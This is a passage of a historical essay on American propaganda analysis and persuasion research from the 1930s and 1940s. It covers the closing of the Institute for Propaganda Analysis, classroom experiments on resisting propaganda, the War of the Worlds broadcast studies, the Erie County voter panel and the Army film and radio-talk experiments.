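By the time Garber's article appeared, the bulletin had stopped. The final issue, headed "We say au revoir" and dated 9 January 1942, announced that the board had voted to suspend operations during the war. It explained that people could easily misunderstand dispassionate analysis in an emergency, and that opponents of the government might misuse it. It added that the Institute would damage its integrity "as a scientific body" if it took up propaganda itself.

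Miller had seen a draft and objected. He believed the country needed propaganda analysis even more in wartime. The "simple fact", he wrote, was that the Institute "does not have the money to continue publication", because too many subscribers had failed to renew.

Miller's account is easy to believe. Filene had promised three years of support in 1937, so his money was due to end in 1940. At $2 each, 4,000 subscriptions brought in $8,000 a year, less than the original grant, and circulation was falling quickly. The Institute had found other donors, including the American Jewish Committee and the Whitney Foundation, but evidently not enough. Miller was also writing privately, so he had less reason than the board to give a dignified explanation. But he had just lost an argument about whether the Institute should continue in wartime, and may have preferred to think that lack of money was the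 only obstacle.

The timing also counts against the official version. Bauer reports that the draft followed a contentious board meeting in late October 1941, more than a month before Pearl Harbor. American entry into the war may have made the decision final, but the trouble started earlier.

War could still have been the underlying cause, since it was dividing the board long before December. Eduard Lindeman, a former president of the Institute, resigned in 1941 because he was in "complete accord" with Roosevelt's policy of helping Hitler's enemies. He wrote that he had become a partisan and was no longer any use to the Institute. Sproule thinks this change among liberals did more to ruin the seven devices than any weakness in the method. Most opinion leaders wanted the public to be more sceptical in 1937, but by 1941 many of them wanted it to unite against Germany. Readers who agreed had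 an obvious reason not to renew their subscriptions, but nobody seems to have asked them, and some may have grown tired of the bulletin, as Lynd had predicted.

Schiffrin puts more weight on anti-communism. In 1938 the House of Representatives set up a committee on "un-American activities" under Martin Dies, a Texas Democrat. Miller was friendly at first, and in May 1939 he offered Dies the Institute's material on American fascists and the proofs of its forthcoming issue on Coughlin. Relations ended in January 1940, when the Institute wrote in its bulletin that many of the committee's witnesses had offered plenty of gossip and little evidence. Mather, now president of the Institute, later signed a letter asking Congress to shut the committee down.

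In February 1941 Dies's deputy, J. B. Matthews, announced that the committee had been investigating the Institute for two years and wanted to know who was influencing American students. If he was telling the truth, the inquiry was already under way when Miller offered his help. He spoke two days after the *New York Times* reported the figure of a million pupils, so the Institute's success may have made it a more attractive target.

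Attacks also came from the left. A month before Matthews spoke, Alfred Bingham, who edited the anti-communist magazine *Common Sense*, told Miller that the Institute's new editorial director, Clyde Beals, was probably a communist because he had edited a union newspaper. Miller asked for better evidence. Bingham responded by printing the accusation, adding that people had long suspected the Institute of being "a subtle propaganda agency". When the bulletin closed, *Common Sense* took over its unexpired subscriptions.

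Such publicity is unlikely to have helped with schools or donors. It is hard to measure how much harm it did because there are no subscription figures for before and after February 1941. The New York Public Library's *Institute for Propaganda Analysis records* include letters about the allegations and financial statements, so a historian might be able to make a better estimate.

The Institute lost academic standing too gradually for that to explain why its bulletin ended in January 1942. Sproule describes how social scientists came to define science by its methods, above all experiments and counting. The seven devices were too vague and overlapping for quantitative work, and too thin to interest theorists. Doob later said that he would never have used them in scholarly writing after the war. This shift, along with the rise of foundation-funded research on communication, helps explain why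 nobody revived the Institute in 1945.

The Institute most likely closed for both of the reasons that the board and Miller presented as alternatives. It ran out of money, and the approach of war had made it much harder to raise more by driving away some of the people who might have funded or defended the work. The communist allegations probably made matters worse.

### The historians and Miller's dismissal

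Historians disagree about whether the Institute deserved to last. Sproule, who interviewed several of its members, treats it as the high point of a reforming tradition that tried to protect a competent public from powerful institutions, although he accepts that it lacked a theory. Schiffrin is also sympathetic and blames the failure mainly on politics. Elisabeth Fondren, whom Schiffrin cites on the Institute's trouble raising money, regards it as a pioneer of media literacy. Bauer, who has read many of the same papers, calls it a cautionary tale.

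In Bauer's view, the Institute produced propaganda from the start and hid this behind scientific language. It promised to judge propaganda by "democratic principles", which it defined to include the freedom to organise for better working conditions, an issue Americans were fighting over in 1937. Bauer also quotes a letter in which Miller told Beard that a dry, academic start would make "the more conservative readers" accept later analyses that might otherwise upset them. Bauer takes this to show that Miller could not imagine a conservative disagreeing for good reasons. He argues that the Institute blamed propaganda for political disagreement and so treated ordinary opponents as a threat to truth.

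The evidence that Miller and Filene had political aims is strong, but the larger charge fits the letters better than it fits the teaching materials. The preface to the first volume said that citizens must reach their own conclusions while recognising that people they love and respect "are coming to opposite conclusions". The guide for discussion leaders said that agreement was not the purpose and advised them never to seek it on every point. The ABCs told readers to doubt their own opinions first. Lerner and Mumford also attacked the Institute for being too even-handed, which is some evidence against Bauer's view. Both complaints could be justified, because the staff mostly criticised the right in domestic politics but examined British as well as German propaganda about the war.

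Miller's treatment at Teachers College supports Schiffrin's emphasis on politics, although he lost his job after the bulletin had closed. William Russell, the college's dean, disliked his work and suggested in 1939 that he look for another job. In 1943 the college put Miller on leave and never called him back. He had also helped design a programme against racial and religious prejudice for schools in Springfield, Massachusetts, which drew more attacks. The college dismissed him in 1948, saying it was reorganising his department. Miller called this a violation of academic freedom and hired a lawyer to seek $100,000 in damages. Russell defended the decision in a thirteen-page letter, which satisfied the university. The Institute had been dormant since 1942 and formally closed in 1950.

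## Classroom experiments on resisting propaganda, 1932–1948

Others had been testing lessons like Clyde Miller's since the early 1930s, mostly in ordinary schools. Their results were less encouraging than his claim that such lessons immunised students.

The meaning of the results depends largely on how the experimenters defined success. Recognition is the ability to spot a persuasive technique when asked to look for it. Researchers measure resistance, which Miller claimed his lessons built, by how far a message changes someone's opinion or behaviour. A pupil who marks the testimonial in a Coughlin speech has shown recognition, but the test of resistance is whether the pupil thinks worse of Jews afterwards. Resistance is also possible without recognition, since a Methodist who distrusted priests might have dismissed Coughlin without knowing the name of a single propaganda device.

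A teacher can test whether students recognize propaganda in one lesson with a marking key. Testing whether they resist it requires attitude scales before and after they see the propaganda, and a second group who see the same propaganda without having had the lessons. Without the second group, a small change in opinion could mean either that the lessons worked or that the propaganda was weak.

In *Propaganda and Education* (1932), William Biddle of Teachers College, Columbia, wanted teachers to build up resistance to organised uncritical thought. *America's Critical-Thinking Movement in the 1930s & '40s* (2016) reprints a passage in which he called education "the handmaiden of propaganda" and complained that religious groups, communists and super-patriots had all used it to indoctrinate students. Higuchi (2013), in *Critical Thinking Education in the American Propaganda Movement*, describes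 Biddle's theory that people mature from what he called autistic thinking to critical thinking, through personal, family and social stages. R. M. Collier, who was also interested in resistance, measured students' attitudes in 1944 after they had critically examined propaganda. Lamont gives Biddle's aim but no results, and leaves Collier out, so the evidence here comes mainly from four other experiments.

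### Lessons that raised test scores

Around 1940, Arno Jewett tested lessons on resisting propaganda in four Minnesota high schools. Pupils who took the lessons were better than the control groups at telling apart articles that contained different amounts of propaganda. Higuchi reports that the difference was highly significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not show how large the gain was.

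This tested whether pupils could recognize propaganda, and it was probably quite hard, since an article with a little propaganda in it looks more like honest reporting than a stump speech does. But Jewett's pupils knew they were supposed to look for propaganda, while a family listening to the radio on a Sunday afternoon had no such warning.

Edward Glaser studied critical thinking more broadly. In 1938, he and his teacher, Goodwin Watson, turned Watson's old test of fair-mindedness into the Watson–Glaser Tests of Critical Thinking, which the Institute for Propaganda Analysis published. Later that year, pupils in New York and New Jersey took the tests before and after lessons designed to improve critical thinking, including several on logic. Their scores rose significantly more than those of a control group. Glaser published the experiment in 1941.

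Lamont finds this unsurprising. Glaser taught pupils logic and then tested them largely on logic. The result does show that schools could teach the subject, which was worth knowing because psychologists at the time thought of intelligence as fixed. But Glaser had hoped for more. He complained that many educated people "seem unable to keep their wishes from influencing their interpretation of data", and a pupil who can draw the right conclusion from printed premises in a quiet classroom may still fail to do so when the conclusion is unwelcome. The tests measured a reasoning skill that might help pupils both recognize propaganda and resist it. The skill is closer to recognition, because pupils showed it when asked to.

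### The argument over Osborn

*An experiment in teaching resistance to propaganda* (Osborn, 1939) describes work that Wayland Osborn did for a doctorate at the State University of Iowa. He published an article on the work the same year. Later writers give opposite accounts of its results.

Follman and Hernandez, in *An Investigation of the Effects of Four Critical Thinking Procedures*, list Osborn's experiment and Glaser's as "classic studies" in which pupils improved their critical thinking by analysing propaganda. Howard Anderson and Hilda Taba, contributors to the 1942 yearbook of the National Council for the Social Studies, however, cited Osborn's experiment to argue that teaching students the techniques of propaganda had left them as susceptible as before.

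Osborn's own conclusion favours Anderson and Taba, and suggests that he did not see his results as a success. *The NEA's de-emphasis of propaganda in its promotion of critical thinking* (2016) quotes him as writing that his results strongly suggested a person could have knowledge and intelligence "to a high degree and yet be highly susceptible to propaganda influences".

Osborn's conclusion that well-informed, clever pupils could still fall for propaganda doesn't quite prove Anderson and Taba's point, because it doesn't show how the taught pupils compared with the untaught ones. The lessons might have made pupils slightly less susceptible, even if they remained highly so. Follman and Hernandez credit the experiment with improving critical thinking skills, but give it only one sentence and no figures. Perhaps Osborn's pupils learned to analyse propaganda but were still moved by it, in which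 case both accounts would be right about different outcomes. That is a guess, and the University of Iowa has closed its digital copy of the dissertation until 2035. The published conclusion better supports Anderson and Taba's view that the lessons did not make pupils resistant, though they may have helped slightly.

### "Don't Be a Sucker"

The best-documented experiment came after the war and used a film instead of lessons. The Army Signal Corps had made *Don't Be a Sucker* for the armed forces, and cinemas and schools later showed a shortened version. Its hero, Mike, listens to a street speaker who tells "real Americans" to take jobs away from black people and rich foreigners. Mike, who is a Freemason, nods along until the speaker attacks Freemasons. A refugee professor then tells him how the Nazis in Berlin turned the crowd against one minority at a time, and how even the "pure" Germans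 who followed them ended up ruined or dead, and Mike tears up the speaker's pamphlet.

The American Jewish Committee began to study the film's effects in 1947. *Don't Be a Sucker* (Cooper and Schneider, 1948) describes how the researchers randomly divided the second-year students of a Long Island high school into two groups of about 500. One group saw the film at an assembly, along with a film about vaccination. The other saw the vaccination film and a travelogue about South America. Teachers had instructions not to discuss the films. Four weeks later, without anyone mentioning the film, the students answered 100 questions on various subjects, about twenty of which concerned Nazi Germany or relations between groups in America.

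| Statement | Students | Agreed without seeing the film | Agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nazis persecuted Catholics as much as Jews | Catholics | 61% | 72% |
| | Everyone else | 42% | 50% (not significant) |
| Before the war, Hitler improved conditions for "pure Germans" | Protestants | 52% | 26% |
| What happened in Germany could never happen in America | All | 29% | 29% |
| Hardly anyone in America would listen to a man spreading race hate | Less prejudiced | 19% | 29% |
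| | More prejudiced | 32% | 26% (not significant) |

The students had clearly taken in some of what they saw and remembered it a month later, but it had no detectable effect on how they felt about minorities at home. On an index of prejudice against black people and Jews, 26 per cent of the students in each group scored high or very high.

Cooper and Schneider also compared film-goers who had understood a point about Germany with those who had not. Among non-Jewish students who agreed that Hitler rose by divide-and-conquer tactics, 15 per cent were highly prejudiced, compared with 21 per cent of those who did not agree. Cooper and Schneider concluded that students had not applied the lesson to America. That conclusion is too strong, because with groups this small a gap had to be about ten points to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. The students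 were also not randomly assigned to the two groups, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

Worse, the film made some viewers more complacent. The less prejudiced students became more likely to think that a race-hater would find no audience in America. They got this idea from the film itself, in which the Nazi speaker wins over the German crowd while the American crowd mostly sneers and walks off. "They do have the sense, you might say," one viewer said of the Americans. When the researchers asked 326 older girls at a Manhattan high school whether anything in the film suggested that fascism could not happen in America, 92 said yes. They most often mentioned the crowd's reaction to the American speaker, followed by how easily the professor persuaded Mike.

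The film's appeal to minorities to stand together had a similar effect. Among less intelligent students from minority groups (which the researchers defined as everyone except white Protestants), the share who thought America had too many minorities for anyone to persecute a single one rose from 26 per cent to more than 40 per cent. The film's message was that minorities would be safe if they united, but these students seem to have concluded that they were already safe.

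Cooper and Schneider suggest two reasons why so little carried over to American prejudice. Audiences were tired of the Nazis, and several people complained about old newsreel footage, even in scenes the Army had shot for the film. Wartime propaganda had also taught Americans to think of Germans as a different sort of people, in which case the government's earlier persuasion made the film less effective.

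The experiment has problems. The researchers dropped students afterwards to match the two groups on traits such as age and religion, which weakens a random design. This left 368 students in the film group and 491 in the other. The researchers were reassured that the groups did not differ significantly on any question unrelated to the film. But with about 80 such questions, chance alone should produce about four significant differences, so the match is almost too good.

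They also looked at many subgroups. They emphasize that the point about Catholics got through only to Catholics, but Catholics changed by eleven points and everyone else by eight, which is hardly a difference. A finding about jobs for native-born Americans held only for students who were at once more intelligent, of native stock and somewhat prejudiced. The Protestants' change of mind about Hitler is much too large to dismiss on these grounds. The complacency result is less certain, but the interviews had pointed to it before the researchers added it to the questionnaire.

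The first statement in the table is false. The Nazis did persecute Catholics, but not as much as they persecuted Jews. Cooper and Schneider still counted agreement with the statement as a success. By the standards of the seven devices, this was card stacking. The film warned people against manipulators, but it made the Catholic students more likely to believe something false.

Because the researchers measured opinions, their work is better evidence about resistance than Jewett's or Glaser's. It still did not fully test resistance, since none of the students had to listen to a real agitator afterwards. Researchers later added that step to trials of inoculation, in which people are first given a weakened or explained example of manipulation.

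### From propaganda analysis to critical thinking

By 1948 most schools' interest had shifted away from propaganda. The National Council for the Social Studies, a department of the National Education Association, had titled its 1937 yearbook *Education Against Propaganda*. The yearbook concentrated on the propagandist's techniques, much as the Institute for Propaganda Analysis soon would in its materials for student groups. The Council titled its 1942 yearbook *Teaching Critical Thinking in the Social Studies*.

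Anderson, who edited the later volume, and Taba thought the earlier approach was too narrow, and cited Osborn's experiment as evidence. Taba also had an objection that would have applied even if Osborn's lessons had worked. She thought that learning to fend off propaganda might keep bad ideas out of a pupil's head, but did little to help the pupil reason towards good ones.

Lamont puts more emphasis on the war. After the United States joined it, enthusiasm for openly criticising propaganda declined, and social scientists turned to what they called straight thinking. The phrase came from books such as Robert Thouless's *Straight and Crooked Thinking* (1932), which Glaser had given his teachers to read. Straight thinking dealt with the individual's own reasoning rather than the activities of powerful interests, which propaganda analysts had studied, so a teacher could discuss fallacies without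 criticising Allied leaders such as Churchill.

The war can't be the whole explanation, because the change had started earlier. Biddle was writing about critical thinking in 1932, and by June 1940 the idea was broad enough that Richard Gadske wrote a dissertation at Northwestern University on improving it through geometry. Osborn's result was also two years old when the United States entered the war. But one experiment is a weak reason to change a curriculum, and teaching critical thinking had not passed the same test. Glaser's pupils had become better at logic, but he had not shown that they were any harder to fool. If Anderson and Taba were right to fault propaganda analysis for failing to produce resistance, they should have asked for evidence that critical thinking produced it.

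The hopes placed in propaganda analysis carried over to critical thinking. John Studebaker wrote in 1947 that critical thinking was "our only democratic safeguard" against domination by the organs of mass communication. Some of the confusion carried over too. *America's Critical-Thinking Movement in the 1930s & '40s* quotes B. O. Smith, who reported in 1965 from an Illinois project on critical thinking that many people still took the term to mean propaganda analysis, wholesale scepticism or teenage negativity. Teachers had worried in the 1930s that propaganda analysis was making pupils cynical, and the new name had evidently not solved that problem.

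### How the Watson–Glaser tests changed

The tests show the same move away from public controversy. Lamont lists each version's parts, which fall roughly into two kinds.

| Version | Parts that drew on people's own opinions | Parts on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Watson, 1925 | Crossing out distasteful words; certainty on debatable issues; consistency of moral judgments; generalisations about groups | Inference; strong and weak arguments |
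| Watson and Glaser, 1938 | Consistency of opinions; generalisations about groups | Logical reasoning; inference; strong and weak arguments; conclusions from a statement |
| Watson and Glaser, 1952 | None | Inference; recognising assumptions; deduction; interpretation; evaluating arguments |

In the 1938 version, pupils still had to say whether they agreed with statements such as "All Jews would try to cheat a man in a business deal". They also responded to pairs of opposing statements on subjects like the fairness of wages, with each pair split between two parts of the test so that the marker could check whether they contradicted themselves. As in Watson's original test, pupils did not lose marks for their political views. By 1952 Watson and Glaser had dropped both parts.

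Tests were much easier to score without questions of opinion. Watson and Glaser had used a panel of judges to fix the right answers, and rewrote questions until the judges agreed, which was easier to achieve for a syllogism than for an opinion. A test of the scientific attitude, published in 1935 by the psychologist Victor Noll, had shown the difficulty. Its questions about everyday life included whether any nation that persecuted the Jews, as Germany had, "must be totally uncivilized". When another researcher gave the test to scientists, they often disagreed with Noll's answers, except in a section that supplied all the information they needed.

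There was a good reason for the change, but it took the tests further from the problem they had started with. Someone with a perfect score in deduction could accept Coughlin's false count of Jews on the Soviet party's Central Committee and reason flawlessly from it. If his broadcasts had made a pupil readier to agree with sweeping statements about Jews, the 1938 version could have registered some of that effect, but the 1952 version could not. The philosopher Robert Ennis pointed out in 1958 that the later version still relied partly on outside beliefs, because people needed "commonly accepted knowledge" to answer some of the questions.

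Follman and Hernandez used the later test in their own trial of propaganda analysis in Hillsborough County, Florida, in the 1960s. They chose twelve schools, some mostly white and middle-class and others serving poorer pupils. In each school, one teacher taught two ninth-grade English classes. One class used the new material for about three weeks, and the other was a control. Depending on the school, the material was practice in finding propaganda techniques, the commercial *Propaganda Game*, a scheme for classifying thoughts and values, or a self-teaching logic text. Pupils liked the game and the logic text best.

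Follman and Hernandez found no significant gain in the total Watson–Glaser score. Scores rose on four of its five parts, but this is weak evidence that the lessons worked. They printed the full analysis only for inference, where the gain did not differ reliably between the methods and the control classes. The pupils also took a second test of logic and filled in a short form about whether they had enjoyed themselves. Follman and Hernandez did not check whether propaganda had become less likely to persuade the pupils.

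## Persuasion research from The War of the Worlds to the army films

Studying how radio affected adults at home cost far more than the classroom experiments, which could test a few schools at a time. In 1937 the Rockefeller Foundation funded the start of this work with a grant to a radio research project at Princeton. The grant was worth more than $1 million in 2021 prices, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *War of the Worlds*. It supported Hadley Cantril, the first president of Clyde Miller's Institute; the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld; and Frank Stanton, the research director of CBS.

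The researchers wanted to know who listened, when, to what, why and with what effect. Broadcasters already surveyed their audiences, but mainly to sell advertising. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Support for Communications Media in the 1930s and 1940s*, John Marshall, the foundation officer behind the project, wanted it to study listeners' "needs, interests, and capacities" instead of their purchases. Cantril already had a method that combined the networks' surveys with social psychology. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From Mercury to Mars* (2013) credits him with using it as early as 1936, at first to judge how well educational programmes worked.

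### Martians in New Jersey

On Sunday 30 October 1938, CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells's novel about a Martian invasion. The scriptwriter had moved the story from England to New Jersey and told much of it through news bulletins that interrupted a programme of dance music. Americans had spent September listening to real bulletins about the Munich crisis. An announcer said at the start that this was a play, but many people were then listening to the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen on NBC. Some changed stations about twelve minutes in, when an unpopular singer came on, and heard reporters describing a meteorite in a field.

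Stanton heard the broadcast at home, went back to the office and telephoned Lazarsfeld that night, according to Socolow in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'*. CBS interviewed 920 listeners around the country over the next week. With a further $3,000 from a Rockefeller education fund, Cantril's team then interviewed 135 people in and around New Jersey. They chose 107 people whom the broadcast had badly frightened and, for comparison, 28 who had stayed calm. They also went through 12,500 newspaper cuttings and commissioned a national poll, which took six weeks to arrange.

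Cantril (1940), in *The Invasion from Mars*, estimated that at least a million people had been frightened. Lowery and De Fleur (1983), in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, explain the estimate. The poll implied that nine million adults had listened, while C. E. Hooper, which measured audiences by telephone, put the total at about four million. Cantril settled on six million. In the poll, 28 per cent of listeners said they had taken the play for news, and 70 per cent of those said it had frightened or disturbed them. Of six million listeners, that gives 1.7 million who believed it and 1.2 million who were upset.

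The percentages are shaky because people were answering after six weeks of newspaper stories about the panic. Some may have been too embarrassed to admit that they were fooled, and others may have claimed to have heard a famous programme that they missed. The size of the audience is even less certain. The same percentages would give about 800,000 frightened people with Hooper's audience figure and almost 1.8 million with the poll's. A telephone survey of 5,000 households that evening found only about 2 per cent tuned in, according to the Library of Congress (2016). That would be roughly 540,000 of the country's 27 million homes with radios. Even an audience of four million is hard to reconcile with that number, though more families may have switched over after the call.

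### Who checked the story

Cantril's better evidence concerns why some listeners believed the play and others did not. The figures below come from the CBS survey.

| Listeners | Took the play for news | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Heard it from the beginning | 20% | 269 |
| Tuned in later | 63% | 191 |
| Grammar-school education | 46% | 132 |
| High-school education | 36% | 257 |
| College education | 28% | 69 |

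Whether listeners were fooled depended much more on whether they tuned in late than on their schooling. Even among people who heard the opening, a fifth were fooled. Most of them thought real bulletins had interrupted the play, as had happened with other programmes that autumn.

Cantril used the interviews to sort listeners into four groups. The first noticed that the story itself made no sense. One man stopped believing it when people "moved 20 miles in a couple of minutes". The second looked up the programme in the newspaper or tried another station, and learned that it was a play. The third also tried to check, but chose tests that could not settle whether the broadcast was real. One person saw a street full of cars and concluded that people were fleeing, while another saw an empty street and concluded that the roads had been destroyed. When one woman's husband found music on another station,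 she told him that Nero had fiddled while Rome burned. The fourth group never checked, in some cases because they were too frightened. Some had tuned in so late that they missed the Martians and thought the Germans were attacking with gas.

Cantril credited the successful checkers with "critical ability", roughly the capacity to judge what they were hearing well enough to act sensibly on it. The idea is partly circular, since he had no separate test for it and inferred it largely from how people had responded to the broadcast. He used education as a stand-in, and better-educated listeners in the survey did do better, but they also differed in income and much else. He also found that fear could overwhelm critical ability. About a fifth of the late listeners had tuned in because someone told them to, often a frightened friend or relative, and several said they would have checked if they had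 been alone.

This was mixed news for the Institute. The listeners who did best had compared the story with something outside it, which the seven devices did not teach anyone to do. But Cantril was studying a hoax or something close to one, not an attempt to change opinions. Listeners stopped believing in the Martians once they found out that the broadcast was a play, while Coughlin's listeners had no similar moment of correction.

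### Was there a panic?

Historians now doubt that much of a panic took place. Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, draw on work by the historian A. Brad Schwartz and others to write that, on a generous reading, fewer than fifty Americans were frightened enough to run outside. The well-known story of twenty families on one New Jersey block rushing out with wet towels over their faces would alone involve more people than that. Lowery and De Fleur took the story from a magazine article that John Houseman, Welles's co-producer, published ten years after the broadcast.

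Cantril's own team checked reports that hospitals had treated people for shock and found them false, according to Freethink's *War of the Worlds anti-radio propaganda*. He still subtitled his book *A Study in the Psychology of Panic*, although most of the people in his estimate had said only that the broadcast frightened or disturbed them. His interviews could not show how common panic was, because he had sought out people who were badly frightened.

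Pooley and Socolow think that newspapers exaggerated the story to discredit radio, which was taking their advertising. The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth* reports that Schwartz questions that motive because newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity. Publishers could still have resented losing advertisers, but reports of people fleeing a supposed Martian invasion were newsworthy enough to print without that motive.

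The sceptics are probably right that the panic was exaggerated. Their case is weaker if they mean that hardly anyone was fooled, as Pooley and Socolow suggested in an earlier article quoted in Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated 'War of the Worlds' panic*. Over a third of the people in the CBS table took the play for news, and CBS had no obvious reason to inflate that share. A few hundred thousand worried people who stayed at home would fit nearly all the evidence. But the exaggerated version spread, and for decades it served as proof of radio's power over its audience.

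### The Rockefeller seminar

By the time the book came out in 1940, Europe was at war and the Rockefeller Foundation had become more interested in propaganda. Marshall held a seminar on communications from September 1939 to June 1940. Its participants included Lazarsfeld and the propaganda scholar Harold Lasswell.

Christopher Simpson's *Science of Coercion* (1994) gives a hostile account of these meetings. According to Simpson, Lasswell persuaded the group that an elite should systematically manipulate public feeling to protect democracy from dictatorships. Lasswell described this elite as "those who have money to support research". Donald Slesinger, a former dean of social sciences, objected that the group was accepting authoritarian methods presented as democratic ones. "Manipulate" is Simpson's word, and Lasswell might have preferred "inform" or "lead". Still, Lasswell wanted experts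 to help the government produce propaganda, a position far from Miller's.

Simpson reports that the foundation also hoped for a "democratic prophylaxis" that would protect immigrants in particular from Soviet and Axis propaganda. It paid for Lasswell's analysis of propaganda at the Library of Congress, Cantril's opinion research at Princeton, studies of newspaper reading at Chicago, and Lazarsfeld's radio office, which had moved to Columbia University. Miller's Institute was running out of money in the same years and had to look elsewhere for funding.

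### Six hundred voters in Ohio

In May 1940, Lazarsfeld's interviewers knocked on every fourth door in Erie County, Ohio, which had about 43,000 people. Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet wanted to see how people decided between Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. They published the results as *The People's Choice* in 1944. The Rockefeller Foundation, Columbia, *Life* magazine and the pollster Elmo Roper shared the cost.

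Earlier surveys had mostly questioned people once. If 50 per cent of one sample supports a candidate in May and 50 per cent of another does in October, nobody can tell whether all the voters kept the same preference or many switched in both directions. Lazarsfeld's team therefore interviewed the same 600 people every month from May to November, a design known as a panel. Seven interviews might themselves change how people thought about the election, so the researchers also interviewed three matched groups of 600, one group each in July, August and October. Their answers differed little from the panel's.

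About half the panel had chosen a side by May, before either party had nominated anyone, and kept to it. The researchers said the campaign had *reinforced* these voters by giving them arguments for what they already meant to do. It *activated* another 14 per cent, who began undecided and then voted as their background would have predicted. It *converted* only 8 per cent from one candidate to the other. The rest included people who wavered and returned to their original choice, and some who never decided.

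Lazarsfeld's team predicted each person's vote with an index based mainly on income and social standing, religion, and whether the person lived in town or in the country. Willkie won 74 per cent of the group it rated most Republican, such as rich Protestant farmers, and 17 per cent of the group it rated most Democratic, such as Catholic labourers in the town of Sandusky. The index would have picked the right candidate for about two-thirds of the 1,650 people for whom Lowery and De Fleur give figures, while always guessing Willkie would have been right about half the time. That is good for so few facts, but it leaves about a third of the votes unexplained.

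The propaganda mostly reached people who had already decided. In the last twelve days of the campaign, 54 per cent of respondents heard at least one political talk on the radio and 51 per cent read a front-page story about the election. These were largely the same people, and they tended to be older, better educated and more committed. Those who might still have changed their minds were less interested and paid less attention, and little of the material reached them.

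Other people often played a part when undecided voters made up their minds. Disagreement within the family was the most powerful cause of delay. On an average day, more people in Erie County talked about the election than heard a major speech or read a campaign story. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet suggested that ideas often passed from radio and newspapers to "opinion leaders", whom friends and neighbours asked about politics, and from them to everybody else. A trusted person who could reply to questions and objections had an advantage over a speaker on the radio.

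These findings contradict the picture of an audience thinking in unison, but they do not establish that propaganda was weak. Nobody in Erie County missed the 1940 campaign, so the researchers had no comparison group. They saw that half the panel had not changed and inferred that propaganda had kept these people in place. Some would surely have voted the same way without a campaign, while others might have drifted away without the constant encouragement. Eight per cent is also a lot of converts. If they had all moved in the same direction, they would have changed the gap between the candidates by 16 points.

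Both sides in the election also had plenty of money and airtime. Most newspapers backed Willkie, and Roosevelt was a much better radio speaker. Two campaigns of similar strength can each persuade many voters and still barely change the totals. The estimated effects of Coughlin in 1936 and German radio before 1933 are larger than the Erie County results would suggest, but they come from broadcasts that opponents had little chance to answer.

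Lazarsfeld's team also began in May, by which time most voters had been listening to Roosevelt for seven years. If radio had helped make them Democrats during those years, the researchers would have counted the effect as existing loyalty. The findings came too late to help against the demagogues who had alarmed people in the 1930s. Coughlin had been off the air for four years when *The People's Choice* appeared in 1944.

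### What the army films did

The United States Army became the next large sponsor of persuasion research. Its Research Branch set up an experimental section under the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland, with Lazarsfeld among its consultants. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield say in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949) that they did the first study soon after Pearl Harbor, to find out whether documentary films explained the background to the war better than the existing lectures. They then tested the first four films of *Why We Fight*, the series made to show recruits what the war was about.

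Some units saw a film and others did not, and both groups filled in anonymous questionnaires. The results were much the same for every film. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), which had sponsored the book, reported in June 1949 that the films greatly increased what the men knew, had more limited effects on their opinions, and did little or nothing for their motivation.

This disappointed the Army, which had made the films to motivate soldiers rather than to teach them history. Cooper and Schneider later saw a similar pattern with *Don't Be a Sucker*. People can evidently absorb the facts in a piece of persuasion without caring any more about its cause. But the soldiers were a hard test, because both they and the men in the comparison groups had already lived through months of war news, posters and speeches. The experiments therefore measured only what one more film could add.

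More intelligent men learned more from the films, but whether they changed their opinions more or less than other men depended on the question. They moved most towards views that were already more common among intelligent men.

### One side or both

In early 1945 the Army worried that soldiers were too confident of a quick victory over Japan. Hovland's section used this concern to test whether persuaders are more effective when they admit the other side's arguments. It prepared two radio talks, both of which concluded that the war would last at least two years after Germany's defeat. The first ran for 15 minutes and gave only the reasons for expecting a long war, such as the distances involved and the size of the Japanese army. The second gave the same reasons and added four minutes on American advantages, including naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses.

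In April, eight platoons heard the one-sided talk, eight heard the two-sided talk and eight heard neither. The men had already given their guesses about the length of the war in what they thought was a general survey. Afterwards they answered the question again in a form that asked, as far as they knew, what they thought of the talks. The psychologists had complete answers from 625 men. Schramm (1954), in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, reprints their full results. They counted a change of six months or more in a man's guess and calculated:

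*net effect = (share moving to a longer guess − share moving to a shorter guess) − the same difference among men who heard no talk*

| Men | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school, expected a short war | 44 | 51 |
| Did not finish high school, expected a long war | 64 | −3 |
| Finished high school, expected a short war | 30 | 44 |
| Finished high school, expected a long war | 39 | 54 |

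*Net effect in percentage points.*

The two talks were about equally effective overall, and both changed the opinions of many men, far more than the films' disappointing results would suggest. Few soldiers had strong feelings or much information about how long the Pacific war would last, and the speaker seemed to be an expert. The two-sided talk worked better in three of the four groups. It failed completely with less educated men who already agreed with it, perhaps because it gave them objections they had not thought of. That group was tiny, probably fewer than thirty men for each talk, so the 67-point gap between the talks is probably exaggerated, though the psychologists calculated that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

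Neither talk mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan. Among men who expected a short war and were counting on Soviet help, 53 per cent thought the one-sided talk did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 37 per cent for the two-sided talk. Hovland and colleagues concluded that a speaker who appears to cover both sides must deal with every important objection the audience knows, or lose credibility.

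A propagandist could use all of this. Miller's Institute had taught people to be suspicious of card stacking, and many listeners would think a speaker was fair if he admitted the other side's strong points. The army talk admitted some of them, but only to persuade educated doubters of a conclusion the Army had already chosen. The conclusion was also wrong, since Japan surrendered fourteen weeks after Germany, within days of the Soviet declaration of war. Most military experts had honestly expected a longer war, and few of them knew about the atomic bomb. But the soldiers who began with the "unfavorable" opinion were right, and giving it up counted as a success in the experiment.

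### Effects that grew with time

For one film, the psychologists questioned some men soon after they saw it and others later. The men forgot many of the facts, as expected, but some of the changes in opinion lasted and a few became larger. Hovland and colleagues called this the "sleeper effect". They suggested that soldiers had at first discounted the film as Army propaganda, then forgotten where the idea came from.

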